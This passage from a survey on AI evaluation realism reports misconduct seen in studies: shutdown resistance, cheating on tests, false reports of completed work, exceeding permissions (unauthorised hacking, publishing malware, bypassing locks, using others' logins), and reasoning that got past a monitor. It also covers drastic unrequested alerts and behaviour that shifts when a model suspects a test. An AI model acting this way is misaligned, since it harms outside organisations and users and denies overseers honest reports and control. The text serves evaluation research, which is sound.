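5. Divide the number of pairs in which the judge took the test for the real one by the number of all pairs.

If the judge picks the test transcript in 2 of 25 pairs, the realism win rate is 8%. A judge that was guessing would average 50%. A win rate of *w* corresponds roughly to an AUROC of 1 − *w* for a detector of tests, but not exactly, because a judge's pairwise choices need not fit a single scale.

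Kissane and colleagues preferred comparisons to ratings because Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real programming sessions as tests when they asked it to rate single transcripts.

They then gave Petri's auditor real system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), tool definitions and codebases to copy from. In five scenarios, the user asked the agent to fix a bug and forbade it to change the tests, one of which was impossible to pass. The researchers ran ten audits of each scenario with Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, agent and judge. The real material raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

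It did not significantly change how often the agent cheated. There are several possible reasons. Awareness may not have affected this kind of cheating, so that *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> were about equal. The judge could still pick out the test in two thirds of pairs, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model may change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being tested. Fifty audits per condition are also too few to reveal a modest change. The rate rose slightly with Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for cheating, but the uncertainty was large.

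Real material helped much less in a scenario where the agent, Sonnet 4, learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it, because the task itself revealed that it was a test. The win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the seed instruction in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real material brought it to 19.3%.

Part of this may be the judge's tendency to label alarming situations as tests. Kissane and colleagues also compared real transcripts with each other, and Sonnet 4.5 mistook harmful conversations for tests more often than it did ordinary ones. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. In terms of the formula, *a*<sub>D</sub> isn't zero, and it is probably highest in the dangerous situations that matter most. The researchers found a little direct evidence for this. When they gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 real harmful requests, both models wrote that they were being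 tested, but only about 1% of the time.

### Refining each simulated action

Even with better source material, the auditor still has to write every message and tool reply. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used more computation to write each one. The auditor drafts an action, and a copy of the tested model criticises whatever looks artificial. The auditor then rewrites the draft, and another copy of the tested model chooses the version that looks more like real use. In the main experiment, the auditor worked on four drafts in parallel, each with two rounds of criticism. The four resulting versions were then compared in a knockout tournament, and the audit continued with the winner.

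Ahlqvist and colleagues ran 149 seed instructions on four models. Two judge models also scored how concerning the tested model's behaviour was.

| Tested model | Win rate, ordinary audit | Win rate, refined audit | Concerning behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

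It would be easy to read the three increases as misbehaviour that the models had previously hidden. Ahlqvist and colleagues examined the audits of the two Claude models and GPT-5.5 in detail and found a different explanation. Refinement had changed the scenarios as well as their realism. The audits became longer and less direct, harmful requests came later, and users put less pressure on the agent. This happened in much the same way for all three models, but they responded differently:

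- Sonnet 4.6 went along with more harmful requests that looked like routine work. Transcripts with a high score for this kind of behaviour rose from 4 to 19. In one, a partner at a law firm brushed aside its objection, and it drafted entries on grounds that its own memo had just called legally unsound.
- Opus 4.8 more often gave false reports of its own work in long tasks. High-scoring transcripts rose from 5 to 14. In one, it reported that a notice had gone to two people although it had no e-mail tool.
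- GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. High-scoring transcripts fell from 13 to 5.

In one scenario, GPT-5.5 monitored emissions at a power station and could send an alert that also notified the regulator. In the ordinary audit, it found that the plant had reported false figures and sent the alert. A director ordered it to stand down, but it sent a second alert after learning that another false report was due in an hour. The refined audit had no such crisis. No emissions had exceeded a limit, nobody gave GPT-5.5 a blunt order and the plant manager was reachable. It sent one alert, noted that emissions were within limits and left the remaining decision to management.

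GPT-5.5 had also complied with blunt harmful requests more often than the Claude models, and refinement removed many of those requests. The subtler ones that replaced them worked on Sonnet 4.6 but not on GPT-5.5.

The changes in concerning behaviour therefore don't show how much awareness had distorted the ordinary audits. A disguised request may succeed more often than a blunt one even if the agent never considers whether it is being tested. To isolate the effect of awareness, evaluators would have to keep the temptation the same and change only the cues that suggest a test. The fall in GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour also doesn't show that it would be safe in a real crisis.

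Some refined audits also drifted from what they were supposed to test. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for following the seed instruction fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and by less for the others. The score recovered when Ahlqvist and colleagues let Opus 4.8 write the criticisms instead of GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 mentioned the purpose of the audit in 49% of its criticisms, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. But drift doesn't explain the main results, because in the audits that stayed on their subject, win rates still rose and GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour still fell.

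Copies of the tested model also criticise the drafts, choose between them and judge the finished transcript. This is reasonable if the aim is to make the test convincing to that model, but the gain may partly reflect which transcripts the model tends to favour. It also gives a model influence over its own test, though Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign that any model exploited this.

They also ran the agent inside the software programmers use with it, such as Claude Code, so that its system prompt and tool definitions were genuine. This raised the win rate on coding scenarios from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for the other models were not statistically significant.

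Finally, they removed the task cues by starting audits with the opening messages of 50 real programming sessions. The judge compared each audit with the original session. For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, no single method reached a win rate of 20%, even though the task was ordinary and identical in both transcripts. Models can therefore recognise audits even without an alarming scenario, and environment cues remain a serious problem.

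### How far to trust the win rate

A judge's choice also depends on which transcript comes first. Menon tested this in 2026 with ten Petri audits and ten real conversations, showing each pair in both orders. Sonnet 4.5 mistook the audit for the real conversation 30 to 43 percentage points more often when the audit came second. For Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that one transcript "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but accepted it as genuine when it came second.

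The measure also gave different results from the same judges' ratings of single transcripts. No audit had a higher average rating than any real conversation, which would give a win rate of 0%. In direct comparisons with balanced order, the win rate was 28% to 45% for Sonnet 4.5 and 4% to 7% for Opus 4.5. It isn't clear which is closer to the truth, since an agent at work has no real transcript to compare with its own situation.

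For Sonnet 4.5, the order effect is at least as large as the 28-point gain that Kissane and colleagues measured with the same judge. This doesn't overturn their result, because order is unlikely to have produced the gain if it was handled the same way with and without the real material. Their other two measures, spoken awareness and single ratings, also improved. But the 32.8% shouldn't be read as the share of tests that would fool a model. In a small pilot, Menon had Opus 4.5 judge audits made with the same kind of real material, and the audits' win rate was 0% even in the favourable position.

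Menon's sample is small, and both judges come from one company. But the advice to balance the order takes little effort to follow, and a win rate is hard to interpret if it is published without the judge's name and the set of real transcripts.

### Suspicion and safe behaviour in SayDo

A more direct approach is to compare an agent's behaviour in sessions where it suspects a test with its behaviour in other sessions. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) did this with models that control a robot arm or advise on what a robot should do. In each of eleven tasks, a user gives an innocent instruction in a scene that contains a hazard. For example, the user may ask the robot to clear away a knife when the only free place is a child's toy box. If the model declines, the user insists up to three times.

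DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model whose reasoning most often showed suspicion of a test, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes with such suspicion and in 39% of the others. This difference may come from the setting rather than from suspicion making the model more careful. Alt ran every task in six settings, from a chat about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm, and both suspicion and unsafe behaviour varied greatly between them.

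| Setting (110 episodes each) | Episodes with suspicion | Unsafe episodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat about an imagined robot | 67 | 2 |
| Chat in the role of the robot | 47 | 1 |
| Camera image instead of a description | 36 | 23 |
| Written plan of robot commands | 63 | 54 |
| Step-by-step control, text only | 10 | 53 |
| Step-by-step control of a simulated arm | 32 | 88 |

Suspicion was most common in the first chat setting, where the model almost never acted unsafely. If suspicion had no effect within any setting, the mix of settings alone would still produce unsafe rates of about 28% for suspicious episodes and 37% for unsuspicious ones. That accounts for nearly two thirds of the 15-point difference.

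Suspicion may not cause the remaining five or six points either. Some tasks could be both more suspicious and easier to refuse. A model that notices the hazard may also be more likely both to decline and to wonder whether someone planted it. Testing for a causal effect would require an experiment that adds or removes the suspicion while leaving the scene unchanged.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always act more cautiously. In one episode, the same model's task was to pour bleach into hydrochloric acid, which releases chlorine gas. It noted that it was probably in a simulated test and that refusing might be correct, but reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) hints at a possible explanation. Models trained to be more sycophantic also seemed better at detecting signs of a test.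 An agent that tries to please the evaluator may behave well or badly, depending on what it thinks the evaluator wants.

### Real systems taken for simulated ones

Models can also treat the real world as a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking exercises against fictional targets. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and the connection was open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

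Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had reported three of these incidents in July. At the time, the company thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, as they often stated in their reasoning. By September it considered this explanation too generous. It said the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued the task despite the possible harm.

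The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository. Anthropic later showed the tool replies from that session, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the replies to come from real systems. During the session, the model had clearly acknowledged evidence that the systems were real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

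Anthropic also reran the session from a point just before the model committed to the plan. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of reruns, and in 88% when it had stronger evidence that the internet was real. But it continued with the plan in about 45% of reruns either way. Only an explicit statement that the connection was live stopped it from using the original route, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

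This is a problem for any measure based on what a model says about its situation. *SayDo* treats suspicion as something that may influence behaviour, but in this incident the model may have called its surroundings simulated because it had already decided to go on.

In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In reruns, it continued 69% of the time, and 67% of the time when given more evidence that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of those cases were harmless reading. A firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's behaviour depended on permission, so a more realistic environment would not have made it safer.

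Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulated, which may lead a model to assume that it is in a simulation when it is unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that nothing was real. Those episodes were simulated, but the model also applied this reasoning on the internet, where it was wrong.

The company then built a simulated version of the hacking exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In all of these harmful runs, the model had concluded that at least part of its surroundings was fake, and this time it was correct. The auditor had also tried to provoke the behaviour. Here *q*<sub>1</sub> is larger than *q*<sub>0</sub>, so the replication probably overstates how often the models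 would take such actions when they know the systems are real. The replication is still relevant to real use, because the incidents show that *a*<sub>D</sub> can be above zero.

A model's claim that its surroundings are simulated can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident. With the model's reasoning included, the monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to classify the activity as permitted. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. Evaluators would find this weakness only if their monitor test included harmful traces in which the agent had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated.

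## Grounding tests in real activity and checking the forecasts

McHugh criticized the DARPA data in 2000, and Mahoney and Chan did so in 2003, but researchers kept using it. *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful* (Brugger, 2007) called on them to stop using KDD Cup 99, the condensed version of the 1998 traffic. Brugger also wanted the websites hosting the dataset to post a warning, and reviewers to mark down or reject papers that relied on it alone.

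According to Brugger, researchers had gone on using the data "for lack of anything better". By 2007 many in network security would no longer accept a paper based solely on the DARPA data, but data-mining researchers, who knew less about networks, were still publishing results on KDD Cup 99. After running the signature detector Snort on the original DARPA data, Brugger considered the detection results useful but the false-alarm results meaningless.

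The appeal had a limited effect. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) still describes the 1998 data as widely used and attributes this to its long availability. KDD Cup 99 was also convenient because researchers could feed its ready-made features straight into a learning program. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) found no consensus on a general-purpose replacement, though there were many candidates. *Network Intrusion Datasets* lists 89 public datasets released up to 2023, many of them little known.

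The survey gives several reasons why good data is hard to get, and three of them matter for agent tests:

- Privacy applies at least as strongly. Recordings of real networks contain addresses and messages, and removing the messages makes the data useless for detectors that read them. An agent's trace can contain a company's source code or passwords, and a monitor often needs to read exactly that material.
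- The cost of labelling applies less. Even experts can struggle to tell whether network traffic is hostile. A language model can label a million conversations, and the agent's written reasoning may reveal what it was trying to do, but the labels are only as good as the model that assigns them.
- Comparability applies fully. Researchers need fixed data to compare systems fairly, even though fixed data grows out of date. Sharing the data isn't enough either. Papers using the 1998 recordings processed them differently and ended up with different numbers of samples in each class.

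AI developers have an advantage over the intrusion detection researchers because they hold records of how people use their models. They can give an old conversation to a new model to see what it does, and after release they can check whether their predictions were right.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from real conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method of this kind, called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

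1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each known kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
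5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The method needs no invented users or planted bait and, unlike Gram, it samples situations about as often as they occur.

The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, held between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. They used only conversations from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data, and left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The main results therefore cover chat, although the models could use some tools.

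OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts, covering 20 categories for each of three new models. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 per 100,000 replies, an error of that size would mean a forecast of about 15 or 7.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 if one assumes that every rate stays the same as the previous model's.

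Predicting which rates will rise and which will fall is a harder test of the simulation. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing test, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers only nine categories of forbidden content. Over the three releases, the real rate in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the existing test in seven (54%).

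The sample is small, and three of the existing test's six misses concern extremist content. None of the models produced any in that test, so it could not predict a change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the existing test in seven. When smaller changes also count, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the existing test in 16.

### Where the forecasts failed

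The simulation did not beat the assumption of unchanged rates overall. Williams and colleagues scored each GPT-5.4 forecast with

loss = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

where *p* is the forecast rate and *K* is the number of cases the graders found in *N* real replies. The loss is high when the forecast made the observed count improbable. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (*p*-value 0.66 for the hypothesis that it would do better).

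A few common kinds of misbehaviour largely determine this average:

| Misbehaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
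| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted almost exactly that lies about tools would triple. Its advantage there over assuming no change nearly offsets its disadvantage on fabricated facts, where it predicted that the rate would halve but the rate rose. Most of the remaining shortfall comes from calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and acts as though it had carried out a search. The real rate of calculator hacking was 21 times the forecast, while assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three. A developer who relied on the forecast would have believed that the problem was nearly solved.

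The simulation beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is partly a selection effect, since assuming no change is bound to do badly where the change is large. Nobody can identify the categories with large changes before release, but they are the ones a developer most needs to know about. The method can therefore be useful as a warning even if it doesn't improve the average forecast.

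The history of the forecasts also shows why it helps to write them down. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the outcomes. They later found that they had miscopied the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. The error had made the no-change assumption look worse than it was, and correcting it raised the *p*-value from 0.20 to 0.66.

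Step 3, the search for new kinds of misbehaviour, has one success so far. The team ran it retrospectively on GPT-5.1, the first model to show calculator hacking, and found that the search would have caught the problem before release. This is encouraging, but the behaviour was fairly common, and one case is little evidence of how many others the search would miss.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated surroundings differ from the real service, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also running GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations. Let *F* be the forecast rate, from GPT-5.4's replies to old openings, *S* the rate from its simulated replies to its own openings, and *R* the real rate. Then

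*F*/*R* = (*F*/*S*) × (*S*/*R*).

The first factor measures the effect of the old openings, since everything else is the same. The second measures how faithful the environment is, because the model and the kind of opening are the same and only the surroundings differ. The two errors can partly cancel if one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, a difference they have since fixed. If they are right, later forecasts should be much better, which they can test at the next release.

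Old openings may become a bigger problem when a new model gains an ability, because people will start asking it to use that ability. Rates of misbehaviour also often varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. Using the most recent conversations may therefore help, although changes to the system prompt during a deployment make the comparison less clear.

Real openings removed most signs of a test. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts and classified 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every group of conventional tests. *a*<sub>T</sub> and *a*<sub>D</sub> would be almost equal in the formula for evaluation awareness, so awareness could hardly distort the forecast. This assumes that a model detects roughly the same signs of a test when reading a finished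 transcript as when writing a reply.

### Simulating an agent's tools

A chat reply often depends only on the conversation, but an agent's next step may also depend on files, websites and other services. Testers can rarely restore all of these to an earlier state, and letting an unreleased agent act on the live versions could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' replies. They worked with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used coding agents, and gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

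- the original session, so that the same tool call could get the same reply, including any temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it had been at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of tool calls and replies from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

OASIS, by contrast, had only prepared replies. The original session also reproduces some faults that most sandboxes lack, but it is less useful when the new agent takes a very different route from the old one.

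With this help, the realism win rate rose from 11.6% to 49.5%, so the judge could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones. The judge and the simulating model were both GPT-5.4, and the team had spent eight rounds improving the instructions for each, so the result may not hold for a different judge.

The simulation also reproduced GPT-5.4's real rates of misbehaviour in these coding sessions, roughly within the margin of error. That tests the environment, but it isn't a forecast of a new model. The team forecast how GPT-5.5 would behave as a coding agent, but didn't publish a comparison with its actual behaviour. So for agents, the evidence shows only that the simulated tools are realistic. The evidence that deployment simulation can predict a new model's behaviour comes from chat.

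### Why very rare harms escape

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a disaster happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing one. By the 3/*n* rule, a million conversations without a disaster would still be consistent with a rate of three in a million, 30 times the true rate.

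Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky situations more often and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose the agent has administrator rights in 1% of real sessions. Testers could make such sessions half of their sample and then give each one a weight of 0.02 (0.01/0.5) when calculating the overall rate. This would provide far more evidence about dangerous sessions from a sample of the same size. But testers have to know which situations are dangerous, and no weighting can recover a situation that never occurred with the old model. The graders could also miss a rare harm if the model hid its intentions, since several categories depend on reading its reasoning.

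### What outsiders can do

Most evaluators cannot access private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users agreed to publication in exchange for free access to older OpenAI models.

For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better in a category 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at close to the real rate, although the conversations are older than the behaviour.

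The approach is weakest for agents. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks as for the others. About two thirds of the conversations they sampled contain no more than two user messages. WildChat is free, fixed and easy to use, and the same qualities kept the DARPA data in use after it stopped being representative. Sheahan and Carroll want developers to help build newer public collections and check them against private data.

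### Continuing real coding sessions

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, use public data from real agents instead. A continuation audit starts from a real coding session, which an auditor model then steers towards a situation the researchers want to test. Mahoney and Chan did something similar when they added real traffic to simulated attacks.

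The sessions came from SWE-Chat, a public collection of 5,851 recorded sessions with coding agents. Lim and Neo selected 100 in which the agent had written all the code and earlier researchers had found no misbehaviour. A language model chose a natural place to cut each session. The auditor then read everything before the cut and continued the session in the same style, writing the user's messages and the tool outputs for up to three exchanges. Judge models read the whole transcript but scored only the agent's behaviour after the cut.

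The researchers tested three models in three situations, which made 900 audits:

| Situation | Behaviour counted | Audits with the behaviour, lowest and highest model | Highest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's login fails, and a colleague's login is in a nearby file | Using the colleague's login | 1% to 6% | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| The file that the agent has to edit is locked | Getting around the lock | 87% to 94% | GPT-5.6 Terra |
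| The user asks only "how" and "why" questions | Changing files anyway | 6% to 31% | Kimi K3 |

Each model was the worst in one situation, so a test of only one situation would have given a misleading ranking. The low rates for the colleague's login are uncertain because in some audits the agent never ran a command that would have revealed it. As in *ClawsBench*, these agents still count as well behaved.

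The high rates for the locked file may partly reflect an unclear rule, since an agent could reasonably mistake the lock for a fault. Lim and Neo repeated these audits with a written instruction not to edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then followed the rule in every audit, but Kimi K3 still broke it in 13 of 100. In one of those 13, it acknowledged the rule but reasoned that it needed to "work around it".

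A person checked 30 of the verdicts without seeing the judge's answers. The person and the judge agreed on every clear case about logins and locks, but on only seven of ten about questions. The person didn't count edits to comments and documents as misbehaviour, while the judge had been told to count any edit. By the person's standard, only about 55% of the judge's positive verdicts in the question cases were correct, so the 31% for Kimi K3 includes some fairly harmless edits.

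Lim and Neo measured realism on 90 audits that continued ten of the real sessions. The win rate was 0.42 for the audits and 0.43 for the real sessions they started from. When the auditor had to invent the whole scenario, the win rate was 0.29. A check of all 900 audits found no agent that stated it was in a test and five that raised the possibility. The same check flagged one of the 100 real sessions.

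These results probably overstate how realistic the simulated part is. The judge saw the real opening together with the continuation, and a long real opening could make an artificial continuation harder to notice. The session an audit started from accounted for 92% of the variation in win rates. Comparing only the parts after the cut would be a stricter test. All the openings came from sessions with Claude models, but none of the tested models was a Claude, so an agent might have noticed that it hadn't written the earlier messages attributed to it. The judge was a DeepSeek model, which may have affected the scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

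Continuation audits and deployment simulation measure different things. For a given kind of misbehaviour,

rate in real use = share of sessions with the opportunity × rate of misbehaviour when it arises.

Deployment simulation estimates the product, but it produces few cases when the opportunity is rare. A continuation audit creates the opportunity, so it estimates only the second factor, how often the agent takes it. For example, if one session in 500 contained a colleague's login, a rate of 6% would mean about 12 cases in 100,000 sessions. Nobody has measured what share of sessions contain such a login, so Lim and Neo's percentages can't serve as forecasts.

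### A claim limited by its weakest support

Singh and colleagues offer a way to decide how much a test can support. Their framework, *AI Sandboxes*, grades the evidence from a test environment on 15 properties, such as how well it records events, whether others can repeat the test, how realistic its network is and whether results carry over to real use. Each grade is absent, weak, moderate or strong, and applies only to a particular claim. The evaluator then picks out the properties that the claim can't do without and takes the lowest grade:

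support for claim *D* = min *e*(*d*), over all properties *d* that *D* needs,

where *e*(*d*) is the grade of property *d*.

Their example for software agents combines WebArena, which provides copies of websites, and ToolSandbox, which provides tools that remember earlier actions. Suppose an agent completes most tasks there, and its developer claims it can safely use people's real accounts. Observation and repeatability are strong if the developer kept complete records of a fixed set of tasks. Testing against attacks is weak if nobody tried indirect prompt injection, and evidence on consequences is weak if the tools had no irreversible effects. The claim is unsupported because there is no evidence that permission controls would limit the agent on a real account.

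Running ten times as many tasks wouldn't change this grade, since it would improve only properties that are already good enough. The developer can test the permission controls, or make the smaller claim that the agent completes these tasks with these tools. The developer could also claim that the agent is safe behind a particular safeguard, such as a program that blocks all payments. That claim depends less on the agent's judgement, but the developer has to show that the safeguard works.

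The rule prevents the common mistake of letting a strong result on one property make up for missing evidence on another. However, its effect depends on which properties the evaluator considers necessary, and a developer has an interest in keeping that list short. Singh and colleagues require a reason for each choice and admit that some judgement remains. The grades are not probabilities, and strong grades on every property would not prove that an agent is safe.

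The minimum can also hide useful differences. Deployment simulation with an imperfect environment might get only a weak grade for realism, but it predicted most of the large changes correctly. A successful forecast is direct evidence that results carry over, which a list of the environment's features can't provide. The rule is therefore most useful before forecasts have been compared with outcomes.

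### A short protocol

Evaluators can check for the main failures in five steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Score a naive baseline under the same rules as the real monitor. Suitable baselines include a word counter, a list of attack phrases and a program that sees only the length of the trace. A high score points to generator artifacts or leaked labels, and someone should find out which before publishing any other result.
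2. Test the monitor on data from a second source, made by other people with other tools. Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues (2020), in *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods*, concluded that a single dataset can't properly evaluate an intrusion detector. This step catches monitors that have learned one benchmark's templates. Evaluators should run the naive baseline on the second source too, since it may have shortcuts of its own.
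3. State the attack rate in the test and calculate precision for several lower rates. This catches monitors whose alarms would be mostly false in use. The report should also give the unit of counting, such as a tool call or a session.
4. Run a null agent, which does nothing, and an agent that refuses every request. If either passes a test of ability, the scorer is faulty. Both will do well in a test that counts only harmful actions, so such a test should report completed tasks too.
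5. Before release, write down the expected rate of each kind of misbehaviour and fix the method of grading. Measure the same rates after release, and compare the forecast with the assumption that nothing has changed. This can reveal an unrealistic environment, an unrepresentative choice of situations or an agent that behaves differently when it suspects a test. It can't reveal harms too rare to appear in either sample.

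Anyone with access to the benchmark and the monitor can carry out the first four steps. The fifth step requires records of real use, so outside evaluators depend on developers to publish both the forecasts and the outcomes.
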